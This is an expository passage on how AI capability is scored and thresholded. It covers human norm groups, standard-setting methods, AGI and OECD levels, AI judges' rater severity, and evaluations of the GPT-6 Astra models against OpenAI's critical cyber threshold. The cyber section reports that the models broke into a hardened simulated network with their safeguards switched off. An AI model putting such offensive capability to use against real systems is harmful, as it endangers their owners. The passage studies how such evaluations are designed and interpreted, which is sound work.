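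Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they started with five sets of published results and kept only the questions that need no pictures:

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international school assessment | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, another school assessment | pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
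| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | about 97,000 people in the main study, mostly students and three quarters of them in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | about 168,000 people in the UK, middle-aged or older | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, from the study of unreliable models described earlier | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

They then used language models to estimate how the whole world would do. In one PISA question, students calculate a man's walking speed from a formula that relates the length of his steps to how many he takes per minute. The prompt contains the question, a description of the students and their 19% success rate. The model has to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would succeed in 2025, taking into account age, health, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school. A success rate of 19% corresponds to level 0.72. If the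 model answers 8%, the question moves up to level 1.10.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Romero and colleagues tested five language models on a similar problem with a known answer. They gave each model the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. The table shows the range of results across the five models and, where the paper reports it, the result of using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate.

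| | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation with true rates | Error using the subgroup's rate | Correlation using the subgroup's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 | 0.92–0.98 | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 | 0.76–0.83 | | |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 0.53–0.71 | 12.9 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the best language model cut the error by more than half. On TIMSS, three of the five language models had larger errors than the unadjusted subgroup rate, and all five ranked the items by difficulty less accurately. The paper seems to average the two kinds of correlation differently, so the size of the gap in ranking accuracy is uncertain. But TIMSS is the more relevant test because, like a world population, it covers many countries and school systems.

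The TIMSS results also varied by country. In one cluster, which included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the estimates were almost unrelated to item difficulty. Most people live outside the countries where the method did best. Romero and colleagues attribute the difference between clusters to cultural distance from language models' training data. They may be right, but they grouped the countries by how well the method worked and explained the grouping afterwards.

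Even a perfect result on this check would not show that language models can estimate the world's success rate. In the check, the subgroup was always part of the full group, and everyone in both had taken the test. An estimate for the world must also cover billions of people who never took it, including infants and adults who never went to school. The models' estimates for the world varied widely. On TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual rates by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. Without a real sample of the world's population, nobody can tell which estimates are closer to the truth.

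The errors matter most for hard items. If the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 63%, the level is off by only 0.02. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 4%, the level is off by 0.6. A sample of 189 people is too small to distinguish an item that one person in 1,000 could solve from one that nobody could. The upper levels, which matter most for strong AI systems, therefore depend most on the language models' estimates.

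Romero and colleagues used these estimates to check ADeLe, whose rubrics were meant to make success about ten times rarer with each level. They found that this factor, the base, was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. If these figures are right, going up two levels makes success about 1,000 times rarer for volume but only 2.6 times rarer for comprehension, so a model at level 4 on both scales would be much more unusual, compared with people, in volume than in comprehension. The bases are provisional because they depend on the same extrapolation. For understanding other minds, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, with higher levels easier than lower ones, probably because there were too few hard items.

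The choice of norm group is also open to dispute. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world population includes babies and people in cognitive decline, so AI may reach "human level" more easily on their scale than against healthy, educated adults. They use the world population mainly to set the units, and other groups can then be placed on the same scale.

### Putting people on the Epoch scale

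Another approach is to add people to a scale built for models. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It collected human scores from benchmark papers, sorted them into tiers such as Average Human, Skilled Generalist, Domain Expert and Top Performer, and treated each tier as if it were a model. When it included all the benchmarks, Average Human ranked above Domain Expert.

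The human data were part of the problem. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests of common sense, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests. AI models used to do poorly on the common-sense tests, so the method treated those tests as difficult and gave ordinary people credit for doing well on them.

A single axis has a deeper problem that more data can't solve. On the ECI, a person or model with higher capability also has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But ordinary people do well on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and poorly on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite. No pair of capability numbers can fit both results. The lab first tried dropping eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests that people find easy. The tiers then came out in the expected order, and the Domain Expert tier matched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

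In September 2026 the lab published an extension that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which determine how much each ability counts towards its score, so a person can be ahead on puzzles and behind on science. The lab fitted nine human tiers together with the models, and named each axis after looking at which benchmarks depended on it most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
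|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2 | probably above Average Human, below Domain Expert |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above all nine tiers |
| Agentic Capabilities | long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro | about level with Skilled Generalist |
| Legacy QA | older question-answering tests, such as BoolQ | below the human tiers, but untested |

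Stronger models have come out since then. The lab suggests that the lead in science reflects broad recall more than research ability. The human lead on Legacy QA means little, because nobody had run the main benchmarks for that axis on models released after mid-2024.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, the four axes differed between runs of the calculation. The lab therefore assumed that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. It also required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and skilled generalists at least as good as average people, so the order of these human tiers is an assumption of the method rather than a result.

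With these assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four placed the human tiers differently. In those four, the best models were still below Average Human on Fluid Intelligence and close to passing every human tier on Agentic Capabilities. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the available data are not enough to tell whether the best models had overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles.

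The tier labels are also applied loosely. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Skilled Generalist is one computer science PhD student, who scored 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%, was labelled a Top Performer in March and a Domain Expert in September. The label for an estimated score of 89.8% on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, changed from Domain Expert to High School Top Performer. On PRBench, a set of professional tasks in law and finance, the figure for a committee of experts is how often experts agreed with one another, not their score on the tasks.

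### Levels from tasks, units from people

Like Binet and Simon's age levels, the scale that Romero and colleagues propose combines a criterion with a norm. ADeLe's rubrics describe what a task at each level demands (the criterion), but the distance between levels comes from how many people would succeed (the norm). METR's time horizon combines the two in a similar way.

Romero and colleagues defend using people's results to set the levels by comparing it to measuring length. Someone could define the foot as the average length of human feet and then use it to measure tables, or other people's feet. This isn't circular, because once the unit is fixed, measuring a table involves no comparison with anyone's feet. Similarly, once people's results have fixed the levels, researchers can place an AI model on them without testing any more people.

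But the unit has to stay fixed. Suppose schooling improves until 20% of the world's people can solve an item that only 10% could before. If researchers update the norm, the item falls from level 1 to level 0.7, and a model that can solve items only up to that difficulty appears to have got worse, although it can still do the same tasks. If they keep using the 2025 population, the levels remain comparable over time, but level 1 gradually stops meaning that one person in ten can solve the item.

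The ECI's human tiers are less of a hybrid, because a label such as Domain Expert describes who took the tests but not any task. Placing a model above that tier compares it with a few groups of people on particular benchmarks. The same item may also test different things in people and in models, a problem covered in a later section.

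## Who decides what score counts as competent?

Under the cut scores in force when GPT-4 took the bar exam, a candidate with 265 points would pass in Minnesota but fail in Arizona. Analyzing the candidate's answers can't show which state is right, because the answers don't show how much law a lawyer ought to know. Someone has to decide that, through a process psychometricians call standard setting.

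### Judging items and judging people

The best-known method takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass. Each expert then estimates the probability that such a candidate would get each item right. The sum of these probabilities is the score that the expert expects from the candidate, and the average across the panel becomes the cut score. Here is a small example with five items and three experts:

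| Item | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 3.10 | 3.35 | 2.55 | 3.00 |

The cut score is 3 out of 5. On a 50-item test with ten items like each of these, it would be 30. Panelist B alone would have set it at 33.5, and panelist C at 25.5. The standard error of the panel's average is about 2.4 points on the longer test, so a different panel of three could easily have set the cut score at 27 or 33.

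Real panels are larger, and the experts usually discuss their estimates and revise them over two or three rounds. Organisers often show them how many candidates would pass. Experts who learn that their cut would fail 80% of candidates tend to lower it. This makes the cut more realistic, but what was supposed to be a judgement about competence then depends partly on how a norm group performed.

The method is harder to apply to AI. An expert who has supervised junior accountants can picture a barely competent one, but what a barely competent model would get wrong is much less clear, because models sometimes fail items that people find easy. The cut score also applies only to the total, so a model could score 3 by passing items 3, 4 and 5 and failing the two easiest. An organisation that would not accept such a model needs a separate minimum for the basic items.

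In the bookmark method, introduced in the 1990s, experts receive a booklet of test items ordered from easiest to hardest, with difficulty estimated from earlier test results. Each expert places a bookmark after the last item that a barely competent candidate would have a good chance of answering correctly, usually two in three. The cut score is the ability level at which a test-taker has that chance of answering the bookmarked item correctly. For a two-in-three chance, this is 0.69 units above the item's difficulty on the Rasch scale.

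A bookmarked item with a difficulty of 0.5 therefore gives a cut at an ability of 1.19. With the same bookmark, the cut would be 0.5 if the organisers had defined a good chance as 50%, and 1.89 if they had defined it as 80%. The organisers' choice of percentage can change who passes, because experts who are asked about a higher chance of success should in theory place the bookmark earlier to compensate, but tend not to move it far enough.

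The contrasting-groups method relies on judgements about people instead of items. Teachers or supervisors sort people they know into competent and not competent, without seeing their test scores. Both groups then take the test, and the organisers look for the score that best separates them. Suppose the competent group averages 42 out of 50 and the other group 34, both with a standard deviation of 4. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut of 38 misclassifies about 16% of each group. A cut of 42 passes only about 2% of the people judged not competent, but it fails half of the competent ones. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

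A company could do the same with AI by recording which models its staff found good enough in real work and then comparing those models' test scores. That would avoid having to imagine a barely competent model. But it would require many models, and the staff would still need some idea of what counts as good enough.

### Glass's charge and the NAEP dispute

Glass's *Standards and Criteria* traced how "criterion" came to mean a pass mark, and it also attacked pass marks. Glass concluded that every method he had examined for setting them either was arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. For example, he cited a comparison by Andrew and Hecht in which two respectable methods gave pass marks roughly 20 percentage points apart on the same test. He did not think people should avoid all arbitrary decisions, but he thought educators would do better to ask whether performance was rising or falling,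 which they can find out without defining competence.

Popham replied that "arbitrary" can describe either a decision made on a whim or one that rests on judgement. Cut scores are arbitrary in the second sense, but so are speed limits and food safety standards, which few people would want to abolish. Popham is right that careful judgement is better than a whim, but his reply doesn't answer the evidence from Andrew and Hecht, because the experts in that comparison were careful and the method still made a large difference.

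The longest-running argument over cut scores in the United States concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of the country's schoolchildren. In 1990 its governing board adopted three achievement levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, and set the cuts with versions of the Angoff method. Three evaluators the board had hired, Daniel Stufflebeam, Richard Jaeger and Michael Scriven, severely criticised the first attempt in 1991, and the board ended their contract. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the board's approach led to misleading interpretations.

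A panel of the National Academy of Education went further the same year and called the Angoff method fundamentally flawed for this purpose. Its chairman was Robert Glaser, who had popularised criterion-referenced measurement 30 years earlier. The panel argued that it is nearly impossible to estimate the probability that an imaginary student would answer an item correctly. It based this partly on the finding that the experts' judgements implied different cut scores for easy and hard items, and for multiple-choice and written ones.

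The Rasch formula shows why that is a problem. Suppose experts give the barely proficient student an 80% chance on an item of difficulty −1 and a 40% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The first estimate implies an ability of about 0.4, and the second implies about 1.6. The same student can't have both abilities, so the final cut score depends on how many easy and hard items the test contains.

In 1999 a committee of the National Research Council repeated the charge that the process was fundamentally flawed, and added that it had produced unreasonable results. Ronald Hambleton and ten other measurement specialists, several of whom had worked on the levels, replied that the committee had relied on old and one-sided evidence. They pointed out that the Angoff method was the most widely used and studied method, and defended the care taken with NAEP's version. These are fair points about how the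 board did its work, but they are a weaker answer to the inconsistent judgements, because a widely used method can still give inconsistent results.

A further official review, published by the National Academies in 2017, was milder. It found that the 1992 procedures had followed the accepted practice of the time. It advised keeping the cut scores, partly because users had relied on them for decades, but asked for better evidence of what students at each level can do. At that time, the levels were still officially in trial use, more than 25 years after the board adopted them.

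Many people also misread the labels, taking "Proficient" to mean working at grade level, although the board meant something more demanding. In 2024, 30% of eighth-graders reached Proficient in reading and 67% reached at least Basic. From the same results, one newspaper could report that 70% of eighth-graders can't read properly and another that two thirds can.

### Mistakes near the line

Even if everyone agrees on a cut score, a test with a limited number of items will put some test-takers on the wrong side of it. Suppose a buyer wants a model that succeeds on at least 80% of a certain kind of task, and tests each candidate on 50 randomly chosen tasks with a cut of 40. A model with a true success rate of 78% isn't good enough. It expects 50 × 0.78 = 39 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.78 × 0.22), or about 2.9. The cut is only a third of a standard deviation above the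 expected score, so the model passes more than four times in ten:

| True success rate | Chance of scoring at least 40 out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 8% |
| 78% | 44% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 82% | 72% |
| 90% | 99% |

The test is good at rejecting models at 70% and accepting models at 90%, but unreliable between about 75% and 85%. A single generously marked answer can raise a score from 39 to 40 (the next section covers how much examiners differ). Allowing repeated attempts makes the test less reliable. If a developer can take it three times, with new tasks each time, and report only the best result, the 78% model passes 83% of the time.

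The buyer can protect against bad models by raising the cut. With a cut of 45, the 78% model passes about 2% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 90% fails 38% of the time. A longer test avoids this trade-off. With 500 tasks and a cut of 400, the 78% model passes about 15% of the time, and with 2,000 tasks and a cut of 1,600 it passes about 2% of the time.

Passing a model that falls slightly short of the required score may hardly matter. A buyer who needed 80% and got 78% will see 20 extra failures in every 1,000 tasks. The mistake is more serious if the pass changes how people use the model, for example because staff stop checking its work. A report that gives the score and its margin of error along with the pass lets readers see how close the model was to the passing score.

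### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a set of levels for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The names of the levels sound like descriptions of competence, but above the first two they are percentiles:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
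| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the same thresholds for levels 2 to 4 but calls level 4 "Exceptional". A system's level for a narrow task is separate from its level for general ability across most cognitive tasks.

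The levels are named as competence levels, but they are norm-referenced, meaning that they compare a system's performance with that of a group of people. Suppose the median specialist misses 10% of tumours of a certain kind. A system at level 2, "Competent", may also miss 10%, and the label doesn't show whether a hospital should accept that miss rate.

"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are fluent and literate in English. This restriction makes a large difference for rare skills. Suppose 10% of adults can program, and a system programs better than all the adults who can't and a fifth of those who can. It would be at the 92nd percentile of all adults, which would make it an Expert, but at the 20th percentile of programmers, which is below Competent.

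Morris and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, from published results and their own experience with the systems. They described the ratings as approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for deciding them. They placed ChatGPT and similar chatbots at level 1 for general ability, and no system had reached level 2. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the ratings of narrow systems, which put voice assistants such as Siri at level 2 and the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo at level 4.

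Those ratings are now three years old. Google DeepMind's follow-up, the 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, doesn't update them and illustrates its method only with hypothetical systems. It replaces the single general level with a percentile for each of its ten abilities. These percentiles are relative to educated adults in general rather than people skilled at the task, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier levels. Burnell and colleagues say that several abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition, still lack good tests.

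They suggest that a system above the median on all ten abilities would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample. The system would beat half of the sample on each ability, but they may be different people each time. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only about one person in 1,000 on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, though still below half.

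### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote its levels as descriptions of what AI systems can do. Its AI Capability Indicators consist of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as the retrieval done by Google Search, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives ratings for November 2024:

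| Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Language | Social interaction |
| Creativity | Problem solving |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Vision | Manipulation (handling objects) |
| | Robotic intelligence |

About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The experts used test results where they existed and their own judgement where they didn't, which was often the case for creativity and social interaction. They decide whether the evidence fits the written description of a level, rather than applying a cut score on any particular test.

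The OECD's rule for that decision isn't entirely clear. One chapter requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably. Another says that AI rated at a level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although a specific system may lack some. The experts gave language models level 3 for language because the models met most of the description, even though they often made up facts and reasoned poorly. Under a strict "all aspects" rule, the models would have stayed at level 2.

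The ratings also describe the best AI of any type, which may not be the type a reader has in mind. Creativity is rated level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games. The experts considered language models typical level 2 systems for creativity, so a company choosing a chatbot to write advertisements would be wrong to rely on the level 3 rating.

All nine ratings are 2 or 3 because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained difficult at the upper ones. The state of AI in 2024 therefore helped determine where the levels are. The descriptions can still serve as fixed criteria from now on if the OECD leaves them unchanged. But two domains with the same rating aren't necessarily equally close to human ability. Some scales also compare AI with average people and others with experts, an inconsistency the OECD wants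 to fix.

The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but the ratings from November 2024 are the latest it has published in this series. They were based on models such as GPT-4o and a preview of o1, so they are a poor guide to current systems. Out-of-date ratings can also distort research that relies on them. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper, compares AI's levels with those that different occupations require, to estimate which jobs AI is most likely to affect. It finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve complex decisions and responsibility. If a rating is one level too low, every occupation that depends on that ability will seem less exposed to AI than it is.

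### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. The thresholds in these frameworks are criterion-referenced, since they describe what a model can do and don't mention other models. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest threshold for cybersecurity is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two conditions, either of which is enough:

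- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A hardened system is one whose owners have taken extra steps to secure it. In the 2025 version of the framework, the definition of the next level down, "High", refers in part to "reasonably hardened targets". The boundary between the two levels therefore depends partly on how well protected a target can be and still count as only "reasonably" hardened.

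OpenAI first raised the possibility that its GPT-6 Astra model was at this level on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule it out after preliminary tests and expert assessments. Because of this, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

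Acting on "cannot rule out" amounts to using a lower cut score. This is reasonable for a dangerous capability because the worst mistake is to miss a model that has it, whereas a licensing exam has a high cut score if the worst mistake is to pass someone incompetent. If missing such a model does ten times as much harm as taking unnecessary precautions, a developer should take precautions whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

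The September decision was based on several pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it also built a test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

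OpenAI doesn't name a score on any of these tests that would count as Critical. It wrote the threshold, chose the evidence and decided the evidence was sufficient. The expert tests are the most relevant because they are closest to what the first condition describes, but that condition requires success against "many" systems, and the tests cover only two, a browser and an operating system.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from an outside company that tested the model, reaches a more limited conclusion. It found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened", and the threshold gives no test for what counts as hardened.

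### Conditions are part of the criterion

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results that bear on the second condition. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network, which AISI calls its hardest so far. The network had strong security controls, and its builders hadn't deliberately left any way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

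The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives a figure of just over five hours, which is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

By these results, the models can break into a hardened network unaided, but only under the conditions of the test:

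- **Safeguards.** AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The public versions have safeguards that are meant to refuse such requests.
- **Defenders.** The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- **Starting access.** A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the beginning, although they had no login details. AISI had intended them to start further outside.
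- **The network.** It was small and had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today. One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons.

Switching off the safeguards is appropriate for measuring what the model can do, but the result can't show what an ordinary customer could do with it. The lack of defenders matters most to a company that has a security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. He also said they don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

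But some conditions may have made the test harder than real life. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved them (a later section covers tests that underestimate what a model can do).

Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78%, with 95% confidence, but only on this network. The network is like a single test item that the models attempted 12 times. The results are strong evidence that the models can succeed reliably on this network, but much weaker evidence about "hardened targets" in general. To assess those, AISI would need to test the models on many different networks.

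ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that AISI considers the results supportive of OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems reasonable, because the models received only a goal and found their own way to it, which is close to the wording of the second condition. But that condition doesn't mention defenders or starting access. The test is good evidence that the models meet it if a "hardened target" only has to be well configured, but leaves the question open if the target must also have people defending it. A threshold that named the type of network, the starting point, the defences and the required success rate would leave less room for argument, and different evaluators could test it in the same way. AISI plans to separate starting points in the next version of its test, with one outside the network and one inside.

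## How much of a score comes from the examiner?

AISI's results needed little human judgement because a model either breaks into a test network or doesn't. Essays, summaries and advice need an examiner, either a person or an AI model, to rate how good they are. An AI examiner, or judge, receives the answer with scoring instructions and returns a rating. Another examiner might rate the same answer differently.

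Severity is an examiner's steady tendency to score the same answers lower or higher than other examiners do. Halo occurs when an overall impression affects ratings of separate qualities, for example when a well-written answer gets a high mark for accuracy despite its factual errors. Drift is a change in an examiner's standards over time. It is usually gradual in people, but an AI judge's standards can change suddenly if its developer replaces the model.

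An inconsistent examiner gives the same answer different scores for no good reason. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by adding typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to an LLM judge's instructions. It separately checks whether the judge agrees with people, since a consistent judge can still be wrong.

Researchers often check examiners by correlating their scores with someone else's, but correlation doesn't detect consistent harshness. If one examiner gives every answer exactly two points less than another, the correlation is still a perfect 1. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy.

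### Separating the answer from the examiner

The many-facet Rasch model extends the Rasch model to ratings by adding a term for the examiner. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

log-odds of the next higher rating = quality − severity − dimension difficulty − threshold

The left side is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of one rating to the chance of the rating just below it. Quality describes the answer, and severity describes the examiner. Dimension difficulty is how hard it is to score well on one aspect, such as coherence. The threshold is how hard it is to move up a particular step of the rating scale, such as from 3 to 4.

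Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between scores of 3 and 4 is 0.5. If the examiner's severity is 0, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1, so a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3. If the examiner's severity is 2, the log-odds are −1, so a 4 is 0.37 times as likely.

An analyst estimates all the terms together from many ratings. This works only if the examiners' marking overlaps. If one examiner marks all of model X's answers and another marks all of model Y's, low scores for Y could mean poor answers or a strict examiner, and the analyst cannot tell which from the scores.

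Human examiners need the same treatment. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 15 trained people who had rated news summaries from 1 to 7 on four dimensions. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale, a habit called centrality, which makes good and bad summaries look more alike than they are.

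The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI models. In the raw averages, a model trained on human-written summaries scored higher than one trained with human feedback. The adjusted scores reversed that order, but so did a simpler statistical model with no examiner terms, so examiner severity can't fully explain the reversal. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit each source separately, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. Their study is therefore better evidence about which examiners were unusual than about which source was best.

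An examiner's severity can also depend on how the questions are asked. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine AI models with thousands of people who had rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. All nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median person. The formula counts this as low severity because a higher rating means a more hateful comment. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the next higher rating fell by almost half. The change was clear for only the four least capable models.

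Correcting for severity also doesn't make examiners agree on individual cases. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to people's and AI judges' ratings of the same 1,600 summaries, then measured how far the ratings were from the model's predictions. For human experts and the larger AI judges, the estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of these remaining errors had a correlation of only 0.09. In the full panels, AI judges had the most trouble with whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had the most trouble with coherence. Sending human reviewers only the cases that AI judges find difficult may therefore miss many that people find difficult, and vice versa.

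### One coefficient for ranks, another for levels

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, asks how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Suppose several judges score every AI system on every item. Each score is then an overall average plus these parts:

| Part of the score | Example | Can it change the order of systems? | Can it change their level? |
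|---|---|---|---|
| System | one system writes better answers | yes, as intended | yes, as intended |
| Item | a question is hard for every system | no | yes |
| Judge | a judge is strict with everyone | no | yes |
| Item-by-judge | a judge is strict about poems | no | yes |
| System-by-item | one system is good at poems | yes | yes |
| System-by-judge | a judge likes one system's style | yes | yes |
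| Remainder | chance differences between runs | yes | yes |

The generalizability coefficient, used for ranking, is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of errors that can change the order. The dependability coefficient is used for absolute decisions, such as whether a system is good enough, and its denominator also includes errors that change only the level of the scores. A judge's constant severity therefore lowers the dependability coefficient but does not affect the generalizability coefficient.

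For example, suppose two judges score six models out of 100, and the cut score is 60:

| Model | First judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 70 |
| C | 76 | 66 |
| D | 68 | 58 |
| E | 65 | 55 |
| F | 62 | 52 |

Both judges rank the six models in the same order, but the first judge passes all of them and the strict judge fails three. The variance between models is about 82, and the variance between the two judges' averages is 50. There is no other variance, so the generalizability coefficient is 82/82, or 1. The dependability coefficient for a single judge is 82/(82 + 50), or 0.62.

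The ranking holds here only because each judge scored every model. If the strict judge had scored A and the first judge had scored C, C would have beaten A 76 to 75.

A dependability coefficient of 0.62 doesn't mean 62% of the pass/fail decisions are right. If the cut score were 50, the strict judge would fail nobody, but the coefficient would still be 0.62. Another version of the coefficient takes the cut score into account, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this version isn't the share of correct decisions either.

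Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points, in a set built so that the correct verdicts were known. At four pass marks, the judge correctly passed or failed answers 90% to 96% of the time, while the coefficient ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Even for error-free verdicts, the coefficient was only 0.54 to 0.68, because it treats the ten points as a sample from a larger set and counts that sampling as error. With one judge and one set of instructions, it also can't separate the judge's errors from differences between answers and between points.

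Zhu recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with correct ones and reporting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. This judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of the points that were present. Anyone using it to decide who passes can therefore expect too many passes.

### Twelve judges mark the same essays

The most detailed audit of AI judges' severity is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), in which 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, except for one that became unavailable before the English essays.

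On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. But the two judges' scores had almost the same correlation with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53), and all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose a judge by correlation would not have known that one choice would lower its students' scores by about 200 points.

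The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and little is known about the people who marked them. It is therefore uncertain how strict each judge is by official standards. This doesn't affect the 219-point spread, because it compares the judges with one another.

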